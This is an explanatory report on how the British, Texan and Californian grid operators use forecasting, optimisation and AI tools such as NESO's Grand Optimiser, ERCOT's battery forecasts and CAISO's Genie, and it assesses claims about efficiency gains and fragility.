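# AI in the balancing of the British, Texan and Californian power grids: efficiency gains and the risk of fragility

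## How a power grid is kept in balance, and where AI could enter

A power grid carries electricity from power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries to homes and businesses. The wires store almost none of it, so the power going in has to equal the power coming out at every moment. Keeping the two equal is called balancing, and each grid has a system operator responsible for it. These are the National Energy System Operator (NESO) in Great Britain, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) in most of Texas, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) in most of California. NESO covers England, Scotland and Wales but not Northern Ireland, which shares a grid with the Republic of Ireland.

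Grid operators have used computers to help with balancing for decades. Machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules, is more recent, and people who talk about AI running the grid often don't distinguish it from the older programs. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what an operator has to do, and how fast.

### Frequency, inertia and reserve

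Mains current alternates at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Britain and 60 in the United States. This frequency shows whether supply and demand match. The large generators on a grid all spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the power stations feed in, the shortfall comes from the generators' spinning energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. NESO has to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions, according to its *What is frequency?*.

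The more energy the spinning machines hold, the more slowly the frequency changes. This resistance to change is called inertia, and NESO's *Energy explained* (2026) compares it to that of a heavy truck, which copes with a bump in the road better than a light car. Wind turbines and solar panels feed the grid through power electronics and do not naturally supply inertia, so when something breaks on a grid that runs mostly on them, there is less time to react.

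Just after a power station fails, the grid's frequency falls at a rate equal to the lost power times the normal frequency, divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines. NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* (2026) gives the minimum inertia as 120 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, in effect 120 gigajoules of stored energy, and the largest sudden loss of generation to guard against as 1,400 MW at present. At those levels, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.29 Hz a second and, if nothing responded, leave the permitted band in under two seconds. NESO expects the largest loss to grow to 1,800 MW as bigger plants connect, and a 2025 review recommended lowering the minimum inertia to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds. If both happen, the time would shrink to a little over one second.

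Britain's fastest frequency response service, Dynamic Containment, has batteries and other plant change their output automatically within half a second, faster than any person could act. Reserve, the capacity that the operator keeps ready to cover forecast errors and sudden failures, is slower. NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026) explains that frequency response starts automatically, while a control room operator dispatches reserve manually.

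If response and reserve fall short, customers lose power, some of them by agreement. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) lists the steps in Texas. Some large users have relays that disconnect them automatically when the frequency drops to a preset level, which must be at least 59.7 Hz. ERCOT can also call on contracted users to cut back once the capacity able to respond immediately falls below 3,000 MW. The next step is to disconnect ordinary customers without their agreement, which engineers call load shedding. *Evolution of the GB inertia market*, by Frontier Economics, describes such an event in Britain on 9 August 2019, which affected more than a million customers.

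Load shedding disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. If it fails to stop the fall in frequency, the remaining generators switch off automatically to avoid damage, and the whole grid blacks out. Restarting it is slow. From 31 December 2026, NESO must be able to restore 60% of British demand within 24 hours of a national blackout and all of it within five days.

The defences have improved since 2019. In 2025 three British power station units failed at the same time and the system stayed stable. NESO credits its new fast services and changed protection settings on tens of thousands of small generators, neither of which required machine learning. It believes the same fault would previously have caused a major frequency excursion or even disconnections. NESO is judging its own system, but the mechanism is plausible.

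### One evening in Texas

On 22 July 2026, during a heat wave, Texas used more electricity than ever before. Solar farms supplied about a third of it at the peak, but their output fell as the sun set. That evening is a good example of what a grid with a lot of solar power has to manage.

Balancing starts the day before, with forecasts of demand, wind and solar for each hour. Demand minus wind and solar is the net load, which gas plants, batteries and other sources have to supply. Forecasts of net load have large errors. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview (July 2026)* (2026) includes a goal of 4,000 MW for the day-ahead forecast's mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction. 4,000 MW is the output of several large power stations.

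Owners of plants and batteries then submit offers, and ERCOT's software computes the cheapest combination for each hour of the next day. People decide what prices to offer and how much reserve the rules require. They also step in when the market has not scheduled enough plants. Every hour, ERCOT runs a further calculation to identify extra plants to switch on, and its operators review the list before orders go out. In July 2026 ERCOT ordered 22 units to switch on this way, mostly because it feared a capacity shortage. On 9 July it issued a formal notice because the hourly run for late afternoon had not finished.

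On the 22nd demand ran well above forecast from early afternoon and peaked at 91,134 MW in the hour ending at 6 pm. Gas plants met 48% of that and solar 32%, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency. The grid was harder to balance around 8 pm, because the sun had set and there was very little wind. Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026), an analysis by a company that tracks grid data, puts the peak of net load at that time at 75,733 MW, some 7,300 MW above the old record. Batteries also set a discharge record that day, at 11,980 MW, but most can run at full power for only an hour or two. By 10 pm they were running down and the price climbed to $378 per megawatt-hour, still a small fraction of the $5,000 cap that prices had hit on a hot evening in August 2024.

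During all this, ERCOT's dispatch software was recalculating every five minutes or so how much each plant and battery should produce. This optimisation, called economic dispatch, finds the cheapest combination of outputs within the limits of plants and power lines. ERCOT sends more than 30 million dispatch instructions a year, according to its *2025 State of the Grid*. That is about one every second, too many to write by hand. The operators watch the results, talk to plant owners by telephone and deal with anything the calculation has no data on. ERCOT compares them to air-traffic controllers, and they train for at least 85 hours a year.

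British engineers are more directly involved in individual decisions. The ordinary market closes an hour before delivery, and NESO takes over through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which it pays plants and batteries to change their output. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes a balancing team that compares the prices on offer with the demand forecast and instructs the most cost-effective units.

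Demand keeps changing between one dispatch and the next, and automatic controls correct the imbalance in two stages. First, each participating plant measures the grid's frequency locally and adjusts its output in proportion to how far the frequency is from normal. A central computer then sends corrections to bring the frequency back to normal. On the Australian grid it does this every four seconds, according to WattClarity's *About System Frequency*, and ERCOT and CAISO buy the same kind of service, which they call regulation. People choose the settings in advance but don't make the individual corrections. The results are good in Texas, where ERCOT scored 183% over the twelve months to July 2026 on a standard North American measure of frequency control that has to stay above 100%.

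### Four kinds of software, and a fifth in private hands

Some of the programs at work that evening, the relays and the automatic frequency controls, follow fixed rules. An engineer picks a threshold or a slope, and the device applies it until somebody changes the setting. The device does not learn, and anyone can check beforehand what it will do at 59.6 Hz.

Dispatch is mathematical optimisation that can handle more than a thousand generating units at once. Engineers specify the goal (lowest cost) and the limits, and they can check any answer against both. A bad answer usually comes from a bad input or a limit that somebody left out of the model.

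Machine learning enters most naturally in forecasting, the step before optimisation. A model trained on past weather and demand estimates tomorrow's solar output, and nobody can fully check the estimate until then. Forecasting doesn't have to rely on machine learning, and NESO's forecasters also use demand curves from previous years and their own judgement of how a sunny bank holiday or a football final will affect demand. But because the optimisation takes the forecast as given, a machine-learned forecast can affect every power station on the grid without controlling any of them, and a forecast error of 4,000 MW leads to an error in the schedule.

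Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest kind of AI to be tried in grid operations and so far the furthest from direct control of the grid. *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025) describes a CAISO pilot that uses them to help manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The model does not tell any power station what to produce, but a mistake could still matter, because having a line out of service at the wrong time leaves fewer options in dispatch.

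All of these belong to the system operator or to equipment that follows its instructions. Batteries bring in software that the operator does not control. A battery's owner earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and has to keep track of the state of charge, the amount of energy left in the battery. Many owners use bidding software, which computes their market offers and submits them to the system operator. This software may combine machine-learned price forecasts with an optimisation.

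NESO already reports that fleets of batteries or car chargers cause abrupt jumps in demand when they switch at the same moment. It does not attribute these jumps to AI. Simple timers and a shared price signal are enough to make thousands of devices switch together. NESO also has limited information about flexible demand, which the British government expects to grow from 2.5 GW in 2025 to between 10 and 12 GW in 2030.

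### The three grids

Texas has the most wind and solar capacity of the three grids. Butler gives 40,739 MW of wind, 38,608 MW of solar and 19,693 MW of storage as of March 2026. CAISO had 12,332 MW of wind, 23,920 MW of solar and 17,125 MW of batteries in August, according to its *Key Statistics* (2026). The California Energy Commission (2026) counts 21,112 MW of batteries statewide, up from less than 700 MW in 2019. California needs these batteries because supply from other sources must rise quickly as the sun sets. On 16 March 2026, it had to rise by about 24,600 MW in three hours, nearly half of the highest demand CAISO has ever served.

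For Britain, output records give a better picture than capacity, because so much of the solar is on local networks where the control room cannot see it directly. Capacity can also mislead, as in an illustrative calculation in NESO's *Winter Outlook 2026/27 Early View* (2026), where 28 GW of wind turbines are equivalent to only 3.9 GW of perfectly reliable plant. NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) gives a spare margin of 5.9 GW this winter, or about 9.5% of peak demand, which implies a forecast peak of about 62 GW.

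| | NESO | ERCOT | CAISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Great Britain | About 90% of Texan demand | About 80% of Californian demand |
| Peak demand | About 62 GW (forecast for a typical winter cold spell) | 91.1 GW (July 2026) | 52.1 GW (September 2022) |
| Record wind output | 23.8 GW (December 2025) | 29.0 GW (May 2026) | 8.3 GW (May 2026) |
| Record solar output | 14.0 GW (July 2025) | 34.7 GW (July 2026) | 23.4 GW (August 2026) |
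| Links to other grids | Cables to France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Ireland | A few direct-current ties | Ordinary power lines to neighbouring states |
| Sources | NESO, NESO | ERCOT, Butler, Grid Status | CAISO |

Britain and Texas trade with their neighbours over direct-current connections, which carry power without tying the frequencies together, so each must hold its own frequency. California belongs to one large alternating-current grid that covers western North America, so a sudden shortage there draws in extra power from neighbours before the frequency changes much. In July 2026 CAISO's trade ranged from 10,018 MW of net imports to 7,302 MW of net exports. CAISO also runs a real-time energy market with participants in 12 states, so its market software reaches well beyond its own grid.

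### Three claims about AI

Most of the instructions on the Texan evening went out without human intervention, but fixed rules and optimisation can account for that without any machine learning. Such automation helps explain the common claim that AI already balances these grids with little human intervention. Testing that claim requires the operators' own documents and records of who, or what, issued the instructions. Growing complexity is also putting the human role under strain. NESO warns that it could start to affect the speed and consistency of control room decisions, and expects the problem to become more serious from 2027.

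People also often claim that AI brings measurable gains, usually lower costs. Better forecasts should let an operator hold less reserve and burn less fuel. The size of the savings depends on what the new forecast replaced, so a trial against the old method is better evidence than a percentage quoted in a press release.

Britain, Texas and California each had a central control room long before the present wave of machine learning, because a grid with one frequency needs somebody to look after the whole of it. ERCOT, for example, has been the system operator for its region since 1996. A fire, a software bug or a cyberattack at such a centre was already dangerous, which is why operators maintain backup systems. The most worrying claim about AI is that it makes the grid fragile by concentrating control in one system, so that a single fault could take everything down. Since control was already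 concentrated, that claim has to rest on what AI adds, such as the same forecasting error entering many decisions at once, or the same bidding program running batteries that look independent of one another.

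## What the three operators say their AI does

In early 2017 National Grid, which then ran the British electricity system, was in talks with DeepMind, Google's AI company, about using machine learning to predict peaks in supply and demand. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said it would be amazing to save 10% of the country's energy use "just from optimisation", according to a 2017 post on Watt-Logic, an energy consultancy's blog.

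DeepMind had some reason for optimism, because its algorithms had cut the energy that Google's data centres used for cooling by 40%. But a data centre has one owner, who can adjust every fan and pump in it. Balancing a grid mostly means choosing which power stations run, and a better choice makes electricity cheaper but doesn't reduce how much people use. Saving 10% of a country's energy would probably have required control over equipment in homes and businesses as well.

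DeepMind later worked on British balancing, though with smaller ambitions. According to NESO's technology investment plan for 2026 to 2028, researchers from DeepMind and the University of Cambridge took part in Volta, a programme that began in 2021 to bring AI into the control room. The programme aims to improve forecasts and operating decisions, and the plan sets no target for national energy use.

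The SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory's Grid Resilience and Intelligence Project (GRIP), a Californian project from the same period, was meant to lead eventually to an autonomous grid that would absorb swings in solar and wind power and respond to storms with minimal human intervention. The actual work was narrower. Watt-Logic describes software that would look for weak points in the network so that engineers could reinforce them, with a first test at a California utility, not at CAISO. Khaled Abdul-Rahman, CAISO's chief information and technology officer, and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that CAISO's operators will keep the final decision and that AI suggestions will remain advisory.

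People were already arguing about fragility when these promises were made. In the comments under the Watt-Logic article, one reader objected that DeepMind's plan would create a single point of failure for the whole grid. Someone replied that attackers had hacked into the Ukrainian grid's control systems in 2015 and that AI was not involved.

### Britain: forecasts and scheduling

Forecasting is the part of NESO's AI work closest to everyday use. NESO's *Cost Monitoring Framework (CMF) Summary* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 NESO improved its short- and medium-term forecasts and connected its real-time predictions to other operational systems. The two projects cost about £8 million that year, in 2018/19 prices. NESO does not name the methods, so it is hard to tell how much of this is machine learning and how much is better data handling.

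NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026), published in June, lists new solar and wind prediction among its milestones for the two financial years to March 2028. It also includes the deployment of Dynamic Reserve Setting, a model for deciding how much reserve to hold, which NESO counts among its AI tools. NESO is also introducing language-model tools for its staff, such as NESO.GPT and a tool for the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies that connect to the grid. These office tools do not dispatch power.

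Scheduling at NESO is still largely manual. From a day ahead until about four hours ahead, engineers compare expected supply and demand, look for hours in which the spare margin is too thin, and work out which generating units they will need. NESO's *Volta* project registration counts 47 steps in this process and calls it "heavily manual".

The Advanced Scheduling Adviser, one of the Volta projects, is an attempt to shorten the process. Faculty AI, a British company, worked with NESO on software that would recommend schedules and test them against different scenarios, though engineers would still choose the schedule. The aim was to find out whether such a tool could work. NESO's *Volta* project summary gives a budget of £1 million, a start in May 2025 and a proposed end in February 2026. NESO now expects a first version in its new dispatch system, the Open Balancing Platform, between April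 and June 2027.

In its investment plan, NESO considered rebuilding its present scheduling method on the new platform without AI. It rejected this option because it would have brought none of the automation NESO wanted and would have kept scheduling deterministic, meaning that engineers plan for one expected course of events. If the wind forecast is 10 GW, they schedule for 10 GW and add a safety margin by judgement. With a probabilistic method, they would also consider, say, 7 GW and 12 GW, how likely each is, and which plants would be useful in all three cases. This is a sensible reason to want new software, but it does not show that the software will be good enough.

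### Volta's Grand Optimiser

The largest part of Volta is the Grand Optimiser. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a framework of several solvers, programs that each work out the best answer to one part of the problem, rather than the single controlling program its name might suggest. The solvers cover energy, reserve and ancillary services (extra services that keep the grid stable). The design must specify the order in which the solvers run and how the result of one affects the others.

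NESO's partner in the design is Tapestry, which belongs to X, the innovation lab of Google's parent company Alphabet. Latief (2025), in *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*, reported the partnership in September 2025, but Tapestry's part in Volta started earlier. Woodhouse (2026), in *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing*, credits Tapestry with the original architecture, which IBM then developed further. Stephen Woodhouse works for AFRY, a consultancy that is also a Volta partner.

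Volta's programme manager, Ahmadi, in *Volta programme*, sets out that architecture in a diagram. It works roughly as follows:

1. Separate models estimate demand net of renewables, the behaviour of power stations, flows on the cables to other countries, the state of the transmission network, the output of small local devices and the amount of reserve the grid needs. Machine learning keeps adjusting these models as new data arrive.
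2. The estimates become a set of possible futures, each with its own path for demand and for wind and solar output.
3. Forward-looking optimisers search for a plan that works over the coming period, with steps marked at 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. They also decide which plants should hold reserve.
4. A real-time optimiser turns the plan into a dispatch for the present moment.
5. A display shows the operators the situation and the proposed actions, and control signals go out to the plants.

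Machine learning is used at the beginning of this process. Steps 3 and 4 use security-constrained economic dispatch, which requires that the network not overload even if a major line or power station fails. ERCOT already uses this method for its five-minute dispatch. So part of what NESO describes as bringing AI into the control room would bring Britain closer to what Texas already does with ordinary optimisation.

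It would still be a big change for Britain. Woodhouse explains that British plant owners decide for themselves when to switch on, and that no central program optimises energy and reserve together. The forward-looking optimisers would also be "time-coupled", meaning they solve for several periods at once. This matters most for batteries. Suppose a battery can run at full power for only an hour. A program that optimises only for the present may use it at 5 pm because it is the cheapest unit on offer, leaving nothing for a worse shortage at 8 pm. A time-coupled program can save the energy for 8 pm, when it is worth more, provided that its forecast is right.

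That condition is the weak point of the design because the same models would supply the solvers for both energy and reserve, so an error in the wind forecast could lead to a poor schedule and too little reserve at the same time. NESO has taken some precautions. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, has a separate verification and validation project within Volta. Ahmadi's roadmap includes tests of how robust the dispatch is, as well as "shadowing", in which new software runs beside the existing system without controlling anything so that engineers can compare the two.

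Nobody has yet used the Grand Optimiser to run the grid. The first stage was a £1.625 million design project that began in August 2024 and was due to end in May 2025, according to NESO's *Volta* project summary. The work with Tapestry was also meant to produce an overall design, a system architecture, a roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. NESO expects to first deploy the Grand Optimiser between January and March 2028, and the June 2026 action plan still listed it as a future milestone. In April 2026, Woodhouse also described it as under development.

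The timetable could slip. NESO lists the risks that scaling up from prototypes may cause performance problems or rework, and that the Open Balancing Platform may not be ready for the new functions. Its budget for this work is £10 million over two years, less than 2% of the £578 million it plans to spend on digital technology. Better software can help NESO find cheaper ways to work around the shortage of lines carrying Scottish wind power south, but it cannot remove that shortage, which is the largest cause of Britain's balancing costs.

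It is less clear than with the Scheduling Adviser who will make the decisions once the system is running. Ahmadi talks of giving operators new tools, but also lists "enhanced or automated operator decision support" as a goal. These are different, because an operator who receives three good options still chooses between them, but is supervising if the software selects one and sends it unless somebody objects. NESO's action plan includes a "safe path to automation" among the outcomes it wants by 2031, so NESO seems to expect people to do less of the work themselves.

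### Texas: forecasts on a screen

ERCOT has used two newer forecasting tools since June 2025. One predicts the combined state of charge of the batteries in Texas, hour by hour. The other predicts how much electricity cryptocurrency miners will use. Dan Woodfin, ERCOT's vice president of system operations, told its board that both are for "general operational awareness" and that staff continue to tune them (Woodfin, 2026, *System Operations Update*).

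The battery forecast helps an operator judge at midday whether batteries will still have energy left after sunset. On the evening of 22 July 2026, for example, they were running down by 10 pm. The model bases its estimate on forecasts of wind, solar and demand, on how ERCOT expects owners to use their batteries, and on how the batteries behaved in the past. Errors in those forecasts carry over into the estimate.

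Cryptocurrency miners can switch off their computers within minutes, and they tend to do so when power is expensive or when they expect one of the summer peaks that determine their share of transmission costs. ERCOT's ordinary demand forecast doesn't explicitly model their response to prices, although it captures some of it from past data. If miners switch off unexpectedly, demand is lower than forecast. The new tool estimates that reduction separately, so operators can judge whether there will be enough energy with it and without it.

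Both forecasts inform the operator's decisions, but neither controls a power station. For example, an operator who sees that the batteries may be empty by 9 pm could decide to have another gas plant ready.

ERCOT's documents differ on whether both tools are AI. Woodfin says that the battery tool uses machine learning and the cryptocurrency tool uses a statistical model. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the technology from the previous August, describes both as machine learning. The difference has little practical importance, since a statistical model is also fitted to data, but it shows that a count of "AI tools" can easily change without any change in the control room.

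The same review says that ERCOT has already deployed machine learning to detect anomalies in market prices, but its more detailed description says that ERCOT is still developing the tool. The existing method relies on fixed rules and could miss some errors for more than six months. Most of the anomalies came from incorrect data going into the dispatch software. A detector that found them sooner would be valuable, but it would check the dispatch rather than carry it out.

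ERCOT's priorities for 2026 also include three applications of generative AI, which produces new text or other content and includes language models. *Approval of the Company's Strategic Plan for AI* (Tirupati, 2026), which chief technology officer Venkat Tirupati presented to a committee of ERCOT's board in April, lists them as a Control Center Operations Assistant, a Resource Integration Agent and a Large Load Study Reviewer. Judging by their names, only the first is for the control room, and the other two would help with connecting new power stations and large users such as data centres.

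Tirupati's presentation was a request for approval, so it is evidence of what ERCOT intended, not of what it has delivered. It also doesn't specify what the assistant would do. In its 2025 review, ERCOT suggested that language models could do anything from answering staff questions about operating procedures to interpreting the state of the grid in an emergency and recommending actions, including load shedding. Mistakes in these two uses would have very different consequences, because an operator can check a quotation from a manual in seconds but may not have time to check a recommendation to cut power to part of a city.

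ERCOT warns in its review that language models lack safety guardrails, have been trained on little specialist data and do not adapt well to physical principles, which limits their reliability in critical applications. It also says it has been slow to adopt machine learning in general because much of its data is incomplete or scattered, few of its staff have the training, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing. Language models have improved a great deal since August 2025, but this does not solve ERCOT's data problems.

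Other AI work at ERCOT is further from balancing. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were working on machine learning to help plan the connection of new projects to the grid. This work could affect which power stations exist in five years, but it has no part in deciding which ones run at a given time.

### California: an assistant for maintenance requests

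CAISO's best-known AI project is Genie, made by the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). It helps staff to process outages, which here usually means that the owner of a power line or generator wants to take it out of service for maintenance, or has had to because of a fault. The word has caused some confusion, because most people use it to mean a blackout. An OATI vice president, Abhimanyu Thakur, told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to manage power outages actively with AI, which a reader could easily take to mean that AI would respond to blackouts.

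CAISO deals with hundreds of these requests a day, especially in spring and autumn. Staff read each one, look up earlier cases and operating procedures, enter the details into CAISO's systems and run calculations to see whether the grid can do without the equipment. A wrong entry can cause problems later, because market software and reliability studies use the same records.

Genie splits this work among several AI agents, programs that each carry out one kind of task. Suppose that a transmission company asks to take a line out of service next Tuesday:

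1. A keyword agent reads the request, including any notes in ordinary prose, and picks out the important terms with the help of CAISO's own dictionary. It flags apparent discrepancies for a person to look at.
2. A similarity-search agent looks through past outages for cases with the same equipment, location or procedure. If an earlier outage of the same line limited flows from a neighbouring state, that is a warning for this one.
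3. Genie searches the operating procedures and points the operator to the documents, and the paragraphs in them, that seem most relevant.
4. It suggests next steps, based on the procedures, the expected conditions and what happened in similar cases.
5. The operator decides what to do with the request. A further agent combines information from different departments into a nightly summary.

Operators can also type questions, such as which maintenance requests might limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. The answer cites the requests and procedures it is based on. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the program first retrieves documents and the language model then writes its answer from them. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan present it as a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make. It helps because operators can check the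 answer against its sources, but it can't show them a relevant document that the search missed.

OATI first met with more than 200 CAISO staff over several months, then trained its models on CAISO's past outages and procedures. By July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and Thakur hoped to have the pilot available in CAISO's outage management software by December. CAISO's review of 2025 still described Genie as a pilot. Further use depends on Genie meeting its performance targets and on approval from CAISO's executives.

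CAISO's first measure of success is how long staff take to review an outage, so it first has to establish how long reviews take without Genie. This is a reasonable measure, but reviews could also get faster because staff accept Genie's suggestions without reading them. To find out whether Genie makes the grid safer or less safe, CAISO would need to know how many bad requests Genie catches, how many it misses, and how often operators notice when it is wrong.

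### How much is left to people

On this evidence, the claim that AI balances the three grids with little human intervention is wrong. The tools that come closest to making decisions about power stations are still at the planning or prototype stage. The tools in use mostly produce forecasts for people to read, and Genie handles paperwork that comes before balancing.

Forecasting is the exception that deserves the most attention. When dispatch software takes in a forecast automatically, nobody approves each number, so this is probably the use of AI with the least human supervision. The lists of AI projects may understate how common it is, because they concentrate on what the operators have built or commissioned themselves, and forecasts bought from outside companies may also use machine learning.

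In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards or penalties that follow. ERCOT does not mention it in its account of the AI it uses now, but names it as an option for some of its future tools, including faster calculations of power flows. ERCOT's review also has a table of possible uses in the power industry, such as frequency control, battery management and restoring power after a blackout. Articles on the web sometimes go further and claim that reinforcement learning already runs a whole national grid.

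The British and Californian documents do not support the claim either. The Grand Optimiser is centred on economic dispatch, with costs and limits that engineers write down, and Genie is a set of language-model tools. An operator that had handed its grid to reinforcement learning would almost certainly mention it in a document about its progress with AI. The claim is therefore very hard to believe for Britain, Texas or California, though such a system could exist in another country.

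The table gives the latest status that the operators or their partners have described for each tool.

| Tool | Kind of software | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESO: forecasts and real-time prediction | Predictive models, methods not named | Improvements delivered in 2025–26; new solar and wind prediction due by March 2028 | Engineers, when they schedule plants |
| NESO: Advanced Scheduling Adviser | AI that recommends schedules | In development; first version due April–June 2027 | Engineers |
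| NESO: Grand Optimiser | Linked optimisers with machine-learned inputs | In development; first deployment due January–March 2028 | Operators, with a degree of automation still to be settled |
| ERCOT: battery charge forecast | Machine learning | In use since June 2025 | Operators, who use it for general awareness |
| ERCOT: cryptocurrency-mining forecast | Statistical model (Woodfin) or machine learning (ERCOT) | In use since June 2025 | Operators, who use it for general awareness |
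| ERCOT: price-anomaly detector | Statistical tests and machine learning | In development in August 2025 | Market validation staff |
| ERCOT: Control Center Operations Assistant | Generative AI | Priority for 2026 | Not specified |
| ERCOT: Resource Integration Agent and Large Load Study Reviewer | Generative AI | Priorities for 2026; not for balancing | Not specified |
| CAISO: Genie | Language models with document search | Pilot in 2025; not for real-time balancing | Operators |

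## Trials of machine-learned forecasts

Britain has the fullest public record of a machine-learned forecast going from research into a control room. Since September 2021 NESO has worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company co-founded by former DeepMind employee Jack Kelly, on predicting solar power. Control room engineers have had the resulting forecast, now called Quartz Solar, on a large screen for more than two years.

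Much of Britain's solar power is on local networks, so control room operators see it only as a reduction in demand. If cloud moves over southern England at lunchtime, demand on the national network appears to rise, and other plants have to make up the difference.

### From clouds to megawatts

Conventional solar forecasts rely on weather models. The Met Office updates its detailed model for the UK eight times a day, so the newest forecast can be three hours old, while satellite images arrive every five minutes. Open Climate Fix's *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2021) explains how the project's first models combined weather forecasts and satellite images with readings from solar panels.

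The most accurate of these models, OptiFlow, compares recent satellite images to work out how the clouds are moving, a technique known as optical flow. It then projects that movement forward to predict the satellite images for the next two hours. A neural network combines each predicted image with the Met Office forecast and the last half-hour of output from up to 128 solar installations in the area. The output data help because an image can show that a dark cloud is coming without showing how much light will get through it.

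OptiFlow gives a range of possible solar outputs with probabilities. On 3 June 2021 there were many small clouds over Britain, and the range was wide. On 20 May there were several layers of thick cloud, and the range was narrow because there was clearly going to be very little solar power. The model forecasts one region at a time, and the regional forecasts are added up to give a national figure.

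Open Climate Fix trained its four models on data from 2020 and tested them at 1,000 random times between January and the start of September 2021. Assuming that each day would repeat the day before gave a mean absolute error of 1,136 MW. NESO's forecast had an error of 650 MW, while the four models had errors between 233 MW (OptiFlow) and 308 MW.

The test compared the forecasts with estimates, because nobody meters most of Britain's solar output. Sheffield Solar, a university group, made the estimates from a sample of installations. Some of the same installations supplied readings to the models, which may have made the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were. The test also left out the last four months of the year. But these problems are unlikely to explain a difference of 417 MW.

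Open Climate Fix also measured how much each kind of data helped. With weather forecasts alone, OptiFlow's average regional error was 9.27% of installed solar capacity, slightly better than the 9.96% of NESO's forecast. Adding the panel readings reduced it to 7.74%, and adding the satellite images reduced it to 6.34%. About four fifths of the improvement over NESO's forecast therefore came with the live data, although it took machine learning to make good use of the images.

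### Four figures for one project

Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (November 2025) announced that Quartz Solar was 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous tools. This figure is OptiFlow's result for forecasts up to two hours ahead, where the average error fell by 64%, from 650 to 233.

NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2026) explains that the control room's live service uses a different model, PVNet, which developed from a simpler network that had an error of 276 MW in the 2021 test. PVNet has improved a great deal since then and may now be better than OptiFlow was, but the 2.8 was not measured on the live service.

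For forecasts up to eight hours ahead, NESO puts the improvement at about 40%. The gain should be smaller over a longer period, because projecting the movement of existing clouds works for only an hour or two. After that, new clouds form and old ones break up, so the forecast depends more on the weather model. Quartz Solar uses PVNet alone for the first six hours, then gradually switches to a second model that predicts the national total directly, up to 36 hours ahead.

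The announcement also claimed that Quartz Solar had halved large errors. NESO recorded errors of 1 GW on 23% of days with its old forecast and on 5% of days with Quartz Solar, a cut of well over half. pv magazine omitted the word "large" and reported that the tool had halved forecasting errors. That different claim is roughly right, since the average error fell by between 40% and 64%.

The 20% comes from an extension of the project, which aimed to cut the average error of Open Climate Fix's own earlier forecast by a further 20% up to four hours ahead. For example, if the old NESO forecast had an error of 500 MW and Open Climate Fix's first version had 300 MW, a further 20% cut would bring the error down to 240 MW, less than half that of the NESO forecast.

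| Figure | New forecast | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times more accurate | OptiFlow, a research model | NESO's forecast in 2021 | Average error up to 2 hours ahead |
| About 40% better | Quartz Solar after its upgrades | NESO's internal forecast and the one published for the market | Accuracy up to 8 hours ahead |
| Halved large errors | Quartz Solar | NESO's previous tools | Large misses; 1 GW errors fell from 23% of days to 5% |
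| 20% reduction | Upgraded Quartz Solar | Open Climate Fix's earlier version | Target for average error up to 4 hours ahead |

### What a better forecast does for reserve

Solar output is only one of the uncertainties that reserve has to cover, so a better solar forecast reduces the need for reserve by much less than it reduces the error in predicted solar output.

A simple example shows by how much. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. An average error of 650 MW then means a standard deviation of about 815 MW, and 233 MW means 292 MW. Suppose that everything else adds an uncertainty of 1,000 MW that has nothing to do with the solar error. Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares and taking the square root:

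- With the old forecast: √(815² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,290 MW
- With the new forecast: √(292² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,042 MW

The solar error has fallen by 64% but the total uncertainty by only 19%. To have enough reserve 99.7% of the time, the operator would need to hold about 2.75 standard deviations of the total uncertainty, which would fall from roughly 3,550 MW to 2,870 MW. The benefit depends heavily on the other uncertainties. If they came to 2,000 MW instead of 1,000 MW, the total uncertainty would fall by only 6%.

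Operators differ in how closely they match reserve to the conditions of the day. ERCOT calculates how much reserve it needs once a year. This helps electricity suppliers plan their costs, but ERCOT acknowledges that the annual calculation could underestimate the need at times and suggests using machine learning to forecast it. In its real-time market, CAISO uses a statistical method called quantile regression to estimate how far net load could differ from the forecast, and buys flexible capacity to cover the difference.

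NESO has traditionally set reserve from statistics on past output and forecast errors. Its Dynamic Reserve Setting tool uses machine learning to estimate, from the time of day, the wind forecast and other conditions, how much reserve would be enough in 99.7% of half-hours. It can recommend more reserve for a day of changeable wind and less for a calm one. In early results, reserve requirements were about 300 MW lower on average, according to NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*.

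The Smith Institute, which built the tool, then tested whether Open Climate Fix's forecasts would reduce reserve further. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024) reports results for six models. Three set upward reserve, which covers a shortage of power, and three set downward reserve, which covers a surplus. In each group, one model sets reserve six hours ahead and two set it the previous morning.

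The probabilistic solar forecast reduced the upward reserve requirement by 85 MW in the six-hour model and by 98 MW in one of the day-ahead models. The third upward model did not use the new data. The downward reserve requirement rose slightly in all three downward models.

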